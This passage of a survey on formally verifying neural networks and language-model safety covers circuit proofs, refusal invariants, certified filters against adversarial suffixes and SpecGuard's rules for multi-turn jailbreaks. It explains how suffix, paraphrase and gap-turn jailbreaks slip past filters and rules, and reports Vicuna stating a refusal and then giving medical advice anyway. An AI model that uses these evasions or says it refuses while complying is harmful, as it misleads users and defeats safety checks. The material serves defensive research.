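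The choice of radius strongly affects the result. At ε = 0.05 on MNIST, a sixth of the customary 0.3, the average provable circuit contained 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. The researchers took their radii from ranges common in verification work or chose them by experiment to balance circuit size against robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius for traffic signs is about a quarter of one brightness step, so the box contains no other image that an 8-bit file can store.

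The tolerance is also generous. The compared values are raw scores, and raising one by 2 multiplies the odds of that class against any other by about 7.4. For the three classifiers, the property limits only the correct class's score, so a circuit can satisfy it and still output a different label. The researchers also tested a property on MNIST that requires the correct class to keep half its lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sampled circuits were robust under it. A reason is given only for TaxiNet's δ of 0.92, which is the network's own typical error.

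### When the rest of the network does the work

Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values passed the check for patching robustness, depending on the network. These figures exclude checks that ran out of time, which were 31% of the total for CIFAR-10. The provable CIFAR-10 circuits contained 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so the proof does little to narrow down which part of the network matters.

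On MNIST, the provable circuits were smaller than the conventional ones, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20, probably because nearby images give the components outside the circuit almost the same values as the original image. In the four-neuron network, A lies between 1.8 and 2.2 for every input within 0.1 of (1, −1). Replacing A and B with their values from any of these inputs changes the score by at most 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.15, a patching-robust circuit could therefore omit both neurons, even though the score depends almost entirely on A.

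When Hadad and colleagues required both kinds of robustness at once, their search removed every component for one image, leaving an empty circuit that they excluded from the results. The property still held because the network's score varied so little near that image that no component had to respond to the actual input. Hadad and colleagues describe the property as holding vacuously, but its precondition was not empty.

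### Several circuits for one behaviour

People find small circuits easier to understand, so Hadad and colleagues also define four degrees of minimality. They illustrate these degrees with a network that combines six components, each outputting 0 or 1, using XOR, under which two equal components cancel out. With inputs x₁ and x₂, the components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0, so the network outputs x₂.

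| Degree | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

Removing components one at a time can stop at v₁, v₂, v₃, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out and must be removed together. The researchers prove that this cannot happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit. They show that adding components is safe in this sense when the circuit has both kinds of robustness and two conditions hold. The patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of component values from different inputs must also occur for some single input. The second condition is demanding, and a trained network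 may not meet it.

The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both compute x₂ and share no components. A proof that a circuit is sufficient therefore does not show that it is the only explanation of the behaviour, even if the circuit is minimal. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the same point about methods with formal guarantees, which certify behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit.

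### Proving accuracy from a known mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They then proved that a network answers correctly for at least a share b of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This property can be stated without interpretability, but interpretability helped them prove a value of b with less computation.

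The networks have a single attention head, which weights the four numbers and passes on a mixture of them. The researchers found that raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and that the head then copies the numbers it has weighted. For the input 63, 62, 62, 62, the largest number gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the weight. If the other three numbers are much smaller, the largest gets nearly all the weight.

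They wrote 102 proof strategies, which fall into three groups:

1. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding.
2. The cubic proof, named after how its cost grows with the range of numbers, checks only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The researchers prove that if the network is right on all such inputs that can be formed from a sequence, it is right on the sequence too.
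3. The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group.

| Strategy | Operations (rounded) | Proved accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
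| Sub-cubic, with two simplified parts | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Same, with a cruder error estimate | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Beyond that, even small reductions in operations lower the proven accuracy a lot.

The "averaging" in the table avoids a common problem, where minimizing each part of a score separately makes the lower bound too low. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always zero, but adding the minimum of each part gives 0 + (−10) = −10. If one part varies mainly with y, the researchers move its average for each y into the other part before finding the minimum, which preserves most of the cancellation.

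A mistaken interpretation cannot make these proofs wrong. Each strategy is a calculation that gives a valid lower bound for any network of the same design. Researchers use the interpretation to choose what to simplify, and the calculation assumes the worst case for everything left unexplained. Because a poor interpretation lowers the bound, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations by their accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be better for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely.

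### Errors that add up

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is "compounding structureless errors". The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying their product introduces only a small error. Simplifying each matrix first would take less computation, but the researchers would then have to assume that the individual errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proved accuracy is too low to be useful.

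Splitting the input range solved a similar problem for the braking network with three copies of one neuron. In this case, the researchers suspect there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case, which would not be guarantees.

### Extensions to other networks

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues applied the approach to networks that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what the middle layer does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer's neurons act like the rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error from its weights, without trying every pair of numbers.

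All these proofs required people to analyse each kind of network by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a route to automation. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activations in all layers with one shared set of features. The error e after layer l satisfies

e_l ≤ K·e_(l−1) + t

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and t is the new error that the layer's own description adds. If K is 3 and t is 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. The researchers tested crosscoders on a story-writing language model with 33 million parameters. They obtained meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but not for the whole model.

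*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves claims about circuits. The largest example is a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks, in a language model the size of GPT-2 (2019). The proof covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The researchers first removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced some attention heads with short programs, so the proof applies only to the modified model.

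*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This makes the finding more dependable, but a stable circuit can still match the network poorly on new inputs.

### Supplying the property or the proof

Gopinath and colleagues had already used activation patterns both as candidate properties and as intermediate steps in proofs. Nobody has to trust an explanation that is used only to construct a proof, because a bad one just weakens the bound. But if the property itself comes from interpretability, someone also has to show that it is worth having.

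Hadad and colleagues' circuit properties compare a network with a part of itself, so the network's mistakes do not count as faults. The same is true of properties mined from activations. At most, engineers can use a proof of a circuit property to find where in the network a mistake arises.

Gross and colleagues measure accuracy against an outside standard, the true maximum, but their accuracy property is an average that counts all inputs equally. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers and does not limit how bad they are. The bound could stay the same even if one particular sequence triggered a dangerous action. The researchers note that their method can use other scores, covering "any aspect of model performance for which we have a formal specification". A proof about harm would therefore first need a formula for harm, which was not needed for the task of finding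 the largest of four numbers.

Both methods are also far from working on deployed language models. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied have 8,320 weights each. The MNIST network of Hadad and colleagues has 10,479 parameters, and their largest network, for traffic signs, has about 273,000 according to its layer sizes. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) has 405 billion, about 1.5 million times as many as the traffic sign network. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve, but they list transformers among the remaining challenges for verification. Neither method has produced a proof of an interpretability claim about safety behaviour in a language model, such as the claim that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request.

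## Stating that a language model always refuses

Finding a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal does not settle when the model ought to refuse. That requirement needs a formula of its own. The obvious candidate is a refusal invariant, a property saying that a model refuses every request in a defined set:

∀x: x ∈ H ⇒ M(x) ∈ R

Here x is a request and M(x) is the model's response. H is the set of harmful requests, and R is the set of responses that count as refusals.

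The formula has the same shape as the braking property, with H as the precondition and R as the postcondition. Engineers could argue about whether "near" in the braking property meant 24 m or 26 m, but a verifier could work with either number. H and R, however, are sets of texts, and nobody has a definition of either set that a program can apply reliably.

Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can get different responses. The formula therefore has to require either that every possible response is a refusal or that the probability of a refusal is at least some stated value, such as 99.9%. A model that refuses every request satisfies the invariant, just as a network that always brakes satisfies the braking property.

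### Which requests are harmful

The simplest definition of H is a finite list. AdvBench, a collection that safety researchers often use, contains 520 harmful prompts. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, running it on all 520 and checking the responses proves the invariant for that list without a verifier. The proof doesn't cover prompts outside the list, including a listed prompt with one word changed.

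A second model can also classify which prompts are unsafe. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models refuse, took 200 prompts from two existing collections and kept only prompts that Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe content, labelled unsafe. The 16 language models tested declined 95% of the requests about violent crimes but only 47% of those in the category "specialized advice", which includes medical and legal questions.

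If H contains everything that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe, about half of the responses in the advice category violate the invariant. Perhaps many of those questions deserved an answer, in which case H is too broad and the models were right to respond. The ACAS Xu engineers also had to decide whether the specification or the network was wrong with φ2, but they had a lookup table to consult. Companies' written policies on refusals settle some of these cases, but they often depend on the user's purpose, which the text of a request may not reveal.

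### Which responses are refusals

R could be a list of phrases, so that a response counts as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". Suppose a user asks for an insulting poem about a classmate:

| Response | Contains a refusal phrase | Delivers the poem |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | No |
| "I can't help with that, but such a poem might go like this", followed by the poem | Yes | Yes |
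| A poem that praises the classmate | No | No |
| Two of the four insulting verses | No | Partly |

The phrase list misclassifies the second and third responses. The error on the second is more dangerous, because the invariant then holds for a model that says it refuses and then provides the content anyway. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) observed this in *NLP Verification* when they instructed the chatbot Vicuna to answer every medical question with one fixed sentence saying that it was not authorised to give medical advice. In several cases, Vicuna produced the sentence and then gave explicit medical advice.

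Li and colleagues therefore judge a response by what it delivers, regardless of any stated refusal or agreement. The first of their taxonomy's three layers records whether the response completes all of the requested task, a recognisable part of it, or none of it. If it completes none, the second layer records the reason given and the third records the wording.

Their results show why fixed phrases no longer identify refusals. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, more than 90% of refusals contained an apology. By early 2026, the share had fallen to between 0 and 4%. A checker that looks for apologies would report nearly every refusal by the newer models as a counterexample. Even a complete list of explicit refusal phrases would miss the 10% of refusals that were only implied. In 39% of refusals, the model went on to give the user some safer help, so a response can contain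 useful content and still be a refusal.

The formula has a further problem, because the praising poem is a refusal if the user asked for insults but full compliance if the user asked for praise. The response alone therefore doesn't determine whether it is a refusal. R has to depend on the request, and the postcondition becomes M(x) ∈ R(x).

Someone also has to decide which borderline cases count as refusals. Across all 3,200 responses, the models declined 77% of requests, complied fully with 17% and complied partly with 4%. A safety filter blocked the remaining 2% before the model could respond. The refusal rate is 77% if only the model's own refusals count, 79% if blocked requests also count, and 83% if partial compliance counts as well.

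People can apply the definition consistently. Two of the researchers, who had refined the rules together in pilot rounds, agreed on the first layer for all 100 responses in a validation set. A formula needs a program to apply the definition. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.5, which matched the human labels for 95 of the 100 responses but refused to classify about 0.5% of the responses in the main study. If such a judge were built into the invariant, it would be a specification network and have the same weakness as the stop-sign detector of Xie and colleagues.

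### A filter that withstands added text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of R by moving the guarantee from the model to a filter that reads the request first. The filter has only two outputs, "harmful" and "safe", so a program can check its output exactly. The paper addresses attacks in which a user adds tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) to get a harmful prompt past the filter.

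Their procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the prompt and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the whole prompt harmful. With F for the filter and EC for the procedure, the property is

F(P) = harmful ⇒ EC(P + α) = harmful, for every α of at most d tokens

where P is the original prompt, α the text added at its end, and d the limit on its length.

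Suppose the limit is 20 and an attacker appends seven tokens to a harmful prompt. The procedure checks the full text, then the text without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20, for a total of 21 checks. The eighth check removes all seven added tokens, leaving the original prompt. If the filter flags that prompt on its own, the procedure also flags the attacked version, whatever the seven tokens were.

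If the filter flags 92 of 100 harmful prompts without a suffix, erase-and-check flags at least those 92 with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. It may also flag some of the other eight, but this isn't guaranteed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of length 20, and the guarantee covers all of them without any needing to be tested.

The proof doesn't depend on the filter's weights, so it works for any filter, even one that never flags anything, in which case the property is vacuous. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on the filter's accuracy on unaltered prompts. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by asking the language model Llama 2 whether a text is harmful, and it flagged 92% of the AdvBench prompts. They trained another from DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, and it flagged all 120 prompts kept for testing.

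Without the extra checks, an automated attack got every test prompt past the DistilBERT filter by adding 12 tokens. A faster variant, which checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts. This variant gives no guarantee, because it may skip the one version that equals the original prompt.

The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker may put the tokens elsewhere. For an input of 20 tokens, of which an attacker may have added up to six, the procedure has to check this many texts:

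| Position of the added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

In the experiments, the DistilBERT version needed 28 seconds per prompt on average for up to six scattered tokens.

### Paraphrases and harmless prompts

The guarantee holds because removing the right tokens restores the original prompt, so it doesn't cover paraphrases. Suppose the filter flags "How do I break into a house?" and a user instead asks "What is the quickest way past a locked front door?" Deleting tokens from the second question can't produce the first. The filter may still flag the second question, but erase-and-check doesn't guarantee that it will. The same is true of translations, requests with a single word replaced by a synonym, and requests spread over several messages.

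Like local robustness, erase-and-check depends on an assumption about labels, namely that adding text never makes a harmful request harmless. The question "How do I kill a process on Linux?" is about stopping a program, but one of its shortened versions is "How do I kill". If the filter flags that version, the procedure has to flag the complete question too, because it cannot distinguish an attacker's suffix from words that give a sentence its meaning.

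Extra checks also give the filter more chances to make a mistake. If each check independently had a 1% chance of flagging a harmless text, 21 checks would flag 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%, of harmless prompts. In tests with a limit of 20 tokens at the end, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless prompts, and the DistilBERT version, whose training data included shortened harmless prompts, flagged 2%. But ChatGPT wrote the 520 harmless prompts used in these experiments, and the filter may wrongly flag a larger share of real users' harmless questions that sound dangerous.

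Kumar and colleagues give no guarantee for harmless prompts because, they argue, nobody has a reason to make a harmless request look harmful. Their property, like the refusal invariant, therefore doesn't penalise a filter that blocks everything. Only the separate test on harmless prompts would reveal such a filter.

### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

Instead of a list, H can be a probability distribution from which prompts come. Kumar and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this case:

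E[EC(P + α)] ≥ E[F(P)], for every α of at most d tokens

where P is a random prompt from the distribution, a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, and E stands for the average. The result covers every permitted suffix but only the average prompt.

A filter that catches 92% of prompts on average might always catch the same 92% and never the rest, or, since Llama 2 answers partly at random, it might catch each prompt 92% of the time. In the second case, the guarantee alone doesn't rule out a chance as high as 57% (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that someone who sends the same prompt ten times gets through at least once.

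The evidence for an average also has to come from the distribution the average is taken over. The researchers estimated the Llama 2 figure from 60,000 random draws and put the error below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. But all the draws came from the same 520 AdvBench prompts, so the large sample averages out Llama 2's randomness without adding information about harmful prompts outside AdvBench.

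The DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 test prompts. If those prompts were independent draws from some distribution, a filter that misses 2.5% of that distribution would still flag all 120 about 5% of the time. This result therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the filter flags at least 97.5% of prompts from the same source.

The same calculation applies to a complete language model. A tester defines a distribution of prompts, for instance by combining a list of harmful tasks with a list of phrasings. The tester then draws prompts from it and has a judge label the model's responses. To claim a refusal rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, the tester needs 2,995 prompts without a failure. This method works on a model of any size and doesn't require access to its weights, so it is far more practical than a proof about them.

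A refusal rate is a probability over randomly drawn prompts, but attackers choose their prompts. A rate of 99.9% allows 1,000 answers in a million harmful requests, and someone who finds one phrasing that works can reuse it. Measuring the rate also requires a judge to label each response, and a judge that mislabels a few in every hundred is too inaccurate to support a claim about one in a thousand.

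### Regions of sentence representations

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, so a guarantee that covers paraphrases needs some measure of meaning. Casadio and colleagues use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences so that sentences with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. One of their test cases covers variants of the question "Are you a robot?" Proposed laws would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and a chatbot can comply only if it recognises the question. The property has the same form as a refusal invariant, except that it requires the chatbot to disclose rather than refuse.

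A small trained classifier takes a sentence's embedding, a list of 30 numbers, and classifies whether the sentence asks about the chatbot's identity. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier outputs "yes" for every point in a box around the embedding of a known identity question. The proof covers the classifier but not the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

Every point in a box around an image is a picture, apart from rounding, but almost every point in a box around a sentence corresponds to nothing that anyone could write. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and "Are you a robot?" lies at (0.30, 0.70). The nearest rewording, "Am I talking to a robot?", lies at (0.34, 0.66). A box with a radius of 0.005 around the first question doesn't contain the second, so a proof for the box covers only one sentence, which the developers could have tested directly.

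The researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap. A program can easily list the meaningful values of the yes-or-no input that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, but no method can turn an arbitrary point in an embedding space back into a sentence.

To measure the gap, Casadio and colleagues started with 3,400 questions about identity and generated 144,500 variants by changing letters and words. They then compared the share of boxes that a verifier could prove with the share of variants that lay inside any box:

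| Region | Boxes proved | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.005 around each question | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Radius 0.05 around each question | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Smallest box around each question and six rewordings | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Same boxes, classifier trained to withstand attacks within them | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| One large box around all questions | 0% | 50.91% |

The small boxes do very well on the measure in the first column, but not on the other. In 30 dimensions, making the radius ten times larger multiplies a box's volume by 10³⁰, and nearly all the proofs then fail. Boxes built from rewordings have a similar average volume to boxes of radius 0.05 but do better on both measures, because their shape follows the way real sentences vary.

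The last column counts variants inside any box, including boxes the verifier did not prove. If the variants were spread evenly over the boxes, the proofs in the fourth row would cover about 22% of all the variants (0.45 × 0.48). The researchers do not report the actual figure. They produced the test variants partly with the same kinds of word changes they used to build the boxes, so coverage of freely written questions is probably lower. On a second task, recognising medical questions, the best verifier proved 88% of the boxes, and 29% of the variants lay inside a box.

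A box can also contain sentences that should be classified differently. When asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about what the chatbot is. If the new sentence's embedding lies in a verified box, the classifier is certain to give the wrong answer, even though the proof is correct.

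Such errors were common. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of identity questions. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. Across all 290 sentence pairs they checked, which included medical questions and simpler edits, their agreement on the labels was too low for the researchers to call satisfactory. If people disagree about which sentences ask "are you a robot?", they will probably disagree more about which ones are harmful.

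Casadio and colleagues advise proving boxes only for the class that the filter must catch, because a safe sentence in a box of dangerous requests leads to an unnecessary refusal, while a dangerous sentence in a box of safe requests would be certified as safe. Unnecessary refusals are still undesirable. In a related experiment, training the classifier on the boxes raised the share of identity questions it caught from 91% to 99%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 96% to 85%.

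### Refusal as a direction in the activations

A third approach uses the model's internal activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this difference, called the refusal direction, to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions. From this and other interventions, they conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

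If refusal depended on a single direction r, one could split the invariant into two properties. Let a(x) be the activations that a request x produces at a chosen layer, r·a(x) the extent to which they point along r, and t a threshold:

1. x ∈ H ⇒ r·a(x) ≥ t
2. r·a(x) ≥ t ⇒ M(x) ∈ R(x)

Together the two properties imply that the model refuses every request in H. The threshold would serve as an intermediate step, like the activation patterns that Gopinath and colleagues used in their proofs about the aircraft network. H in the first property and R in the second are still undefined. Proving the second property for every activation vector beyond the threshold would also run into the embedding gap, because most of those vectors do not come from any possible prompt.

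Later work casts doubt on the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of requests that involved hate speech or crime, were incomplete, or were beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0.

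Suppose r₁ and r₂ are two such directions, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. If a request produces activations equal to 2r₂, their component along r₁ is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the threshold on r₁ is 1.5, the request violates the first property, and the verifier would return it as a counterexample even though the model may well refuse it by way of r₂.

One could instead require the activations to exceed a threshold along at least one of the 11 directions. This "or" condition makes verification slower, and a twelfth kind of refusal might need another direction. The problem may be smaller if H contains only dangerous requests, since the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

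Yet the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. Each made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core set of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a style or subject. For an invariant that concerns only whether a model refuses, the core set might be a better basis than any one direction, but nobody has shown that it is active for every refusal.

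*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found infinite families of directions that can all cause refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, and can represent a request as harmful but still comply.

The second finding affects the choice of r. If r stands for harmfulness, the first property may hold while the second fails, because the model can detect the harm and still answer. If r stands for refusal, the second property becomes plausible, but the first requires showing that every harmful request triggers refusal, which is nearly the original invariant. All of this evidence comes from interventions on sample prompts, so it can suggest a property to test but does not prove that the property holds for other prompts.

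## Rules written from known jailbreaks

The refusal invariant and the guarantees for filters apply to each prompt separately. In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user spreads a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks harmful enough to refuse. One message may introduce a subject, a second may ask for background, and a third may ask the model to continue. A property that rules out such attacks has to cover the whole conversation.

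*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines ten such properties, based on attacks that other researchers had already described. The accompanying program, also called SpecGuard, reads a conversation and raises an alarm if the transcript matches a forbidden pattern. It doesn't need access to the model's weights. It can check finished conversations or run live, holding back each reply until the check is complete.

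### Writing rules where none existed

Engineers who formalise traffic law for automated cars start from rules that lawmakers have already written. According to Li, Chen and colleagues, nobody had written such rules for multi-turn jailbreaks. Researchers had sorted attacks into types, which describe the attacks but don't forbid anything.

They also claim that nobody had applied runtime verification (checking a system's behaviour as it happens) to conversations with a language model, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes an earlier system that did. That system, TemporalGuard, turns the messages of a conversation into yes-or-no facts and checks rules about their order. The narrower claim about jailbreak rules may still be correct.

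The researchers used three kinds of source:

- From safety policies and lists of content risks, they took the boundaries to protect, such as the ban on giving practical methods for a harmful purpose.
- From studies of multi-turn attacks, they took the relations between turns that a rule has to capture. A user may ask the model to continue, make a request more specific, refer back to an earlier aim or try again after a refusal.
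- They used example conversations, including jailbreaks, refusals and harmless exchanges, to write and test the text patterns that detect individual facts.

People wrote these rules, whereas AutoSpec's decision tree derived its rules from labelled data. The researchers wanted to avoid formulas that only repeat a dataset's labels or another detector's verdicts.

Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, can often start from written policies. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can translate such policies into formal rules automatically.

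### Fifteen facts about a conversation

The rules consist of atomic propositions, basic yes-or-no facts such as "the user asks the model to continue". A fact had to pass four tests before the researchers admitted it:

1. SpecGuard can establish it from the conversation so far, without looking ahead.
2. It describes an observation and is not itself a verdict.
3. It separates at least one pair of similar conversations that differ in safety.
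4. Several rules can use it, and SpecGuard can trace it back to the text that supports it.

The second test excludes the fact "the model delivered harmful help", because a rule built on it would only repeat the conclusion. The researchers split it into five smaller facts. Two concern the user (a harmful objective and a request for execution), and three concern the model (substantive content, procedural detail and effective refusal). These facts also satisfy the third test, since a model can refuse a request, answer it with general safety information, or fulfil it in detail.

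The final list has 15 facts:

| Where the fact comes from | Facts |
|---|---|
| History (2) | Harmful context; objective established earlier |
| User's message (6) | Harmful objective; execution request; evasion tactic; continuation; escalation; reference to an earlier objective |
| Model's reply (7) | Substantive content; procedural detail; specific method; help that enables action; targeted harmful content; partial help; effective refusal |

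The second test is less strict than it sounds. The researchers ban 11 verdict-like facts by name, including "the response is unsafe", but "harmful objective" is also a judgement. To decide whether a user has one, SpecGuard needs a working definition of harm. This is the same difficulty as defining the set H in the refusal invariant, except that the definition is now in the text patterns instead of the formula.

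### Ten forbidden patterns

The rules use two temporal operators. F means "in some turn" and X means "in the next turn", where a turn is one user message together with the reply. Most of the rules share a condition that can be called detailed help:

detailed help = substantive content ∧ (procedural detail ∨ specific method ∨ enabling help ∨ targeted content) ∧ ¬ effective refusal

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The complete set of rules, in words, is:

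| Rule | First turn | Next turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful objective and execution request; substantive reply with procedural detail and no refusal | – |
| 2 | Harmful context; substantive reply with a specific method and no refusal | – |
| 3 | Harmful objective and execution request; substantive reply with enabling or targeted content and no refusal | – |
| 4 | Harmful objective and evasion tactic; detailed help | – |
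| 5 | Harmful objective | Continuation; detailed help |
| 6 | Harmful objective | Escalation; detailed help |
| 7 | Effective refusal | Continuation or reference to the objective; detailed help |
| 8 | Partial help | Continuation or escalation; detailed help |
| 9 | Objective established earlier | Continuation or reference to the objective; detailed help |
| 10 | Harmful context; detailed help | Harmful context; detailed help |

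Each of the ten rules triggers an alarm only if the model has given substantive help, not merely because a user made a harmful request. A model that refuses everything therefore satisfies all ten.

Rule 8 doesn't mention a harmful objective or context, so what it matches depends heavily on how the facts are defined. If a model stops halfway through a bread recipe, the user asks it to continue, and the reply names a baking method, the conversation literally matches the rule. To exclude it, the text patterns must ignore partial help and methods that are unrelated to harm.

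### The continuation rule on a short conversation

Rule 5 covers a user who states a harmful objective and then asks the model to continue:

F [ harmful objective ∧ X (continuation ∧ detailed help) ]

SpecGuard converts each rule into a finite automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the turns. The automaton for rule 5 has three states, which can be called "start", "waiting" and "violation". A harmful objective moves it from "start" to "waiting". If the next turn contains a continuation request and detailed help, it moves to "violation" and stays there. Otherwise, it stays in "waiting" if that turn contains a new harmful objective and returns to "start" if not.

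Suppose a user mentions wanting to get into a colleague's email account, and the model answers with general remarks about account security. In one version of the conversation, the user immediately asks the model to go on, and the model lists steps. In the other, the user asks an unrelated question before asking the model to go on.

| Turn | Without a gap | State | With a gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
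| 1 | Harmful objective | Waiting | Harmful objective | Waiting |
| 2 | Continuation, detailed help | Violation | Unrelated question and answer | Start |
| 3 | – | – | Continuation, detailed help | Start |

The user gets the same steps in both versions, but one unrelated turn is enough to escape rule 5. A looser rule would allow any number of turns in between:

F [ harmful objective ∧ X F (continuation ∧ detailed help) ]

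This formula matches both versions, but it can also match a conversation in which the model refuses to help with the email account and, ten turns later, continues a bread recipe at the user's request. If each harmless turn had an independent 2% chance of matching the second half of the rule, checking only the next turn would cause a false alarm in 2% of such conversations. Checking the next 20 turns would cause a false alarm in 33% of them (1 − 0.98²⁰). Li, Chen and colleagues require the two turns to be adjacent to avoid connecting an old objective with unrelated help.

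SpecGuard handles gaps with the two facts about history. In the version with a gap, it can record in turn 2 that an earlier turn established an objective. Rule 9 then matches turns 2 and 3, although the objective dates from turn 1. SpecGuard links a new request to an old objective only if both belong to the same family of risks, which should keep the bread recipe from counting.

The formula still spans only two turns because the text-processing step now stores earlier objectives. That step must also determine when an objective has expired. If it drops one too early, a gap between turns gets past the rule again, and if it keeps one too long, the looser rule's false alarms return.

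### The test on 10,075 conversations

The researchers fixed the facts, text patterns and rules before the evaluation, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the test conversations. They used the same settings for every test set. They also recorded digital fingerprints of the input files and source code so that others can detect later changes. Fixing the rules before the evaluation doesn't rule out that the test sets influenced earlier drafts, but the conversations used for development came from other collections.

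The test sets contain 10,075 conversations with 48,933 turns. Recall is the share of conversations labelled as violations that SpecGuard flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other conversations that it flagged. The last column gives the comparison guard model with the highest F1 score, out of four tested.

| Test set | Conversations | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Best guard model: F1, recall, false-positive rate |
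|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 0.981 | 98.4% | 2.8% | GuardReasoner: 0.759, 62.7%, 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 0.942 | 96.9% | 10.7% | WildGuard: 0.652, 48.8%, 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 0.939 | 90.7% | 3.6% | GuardReasoner: 0.717, 58.3%, 6.5% |

SpecGuard also needs little compute. It took about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary Apple processor, without a graphics card or a call to another model.

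The results for SafeMTData are harder to interpret because its labels mark complete attacks as positive, even if the model's final reply was a refusal. SpecGuard's rules apply only when the model gives substantive help, so SpecGuard should not flag a conversation in which the model never gave any, but the test would count that as a miss.

### Guards that judged one turn at a time

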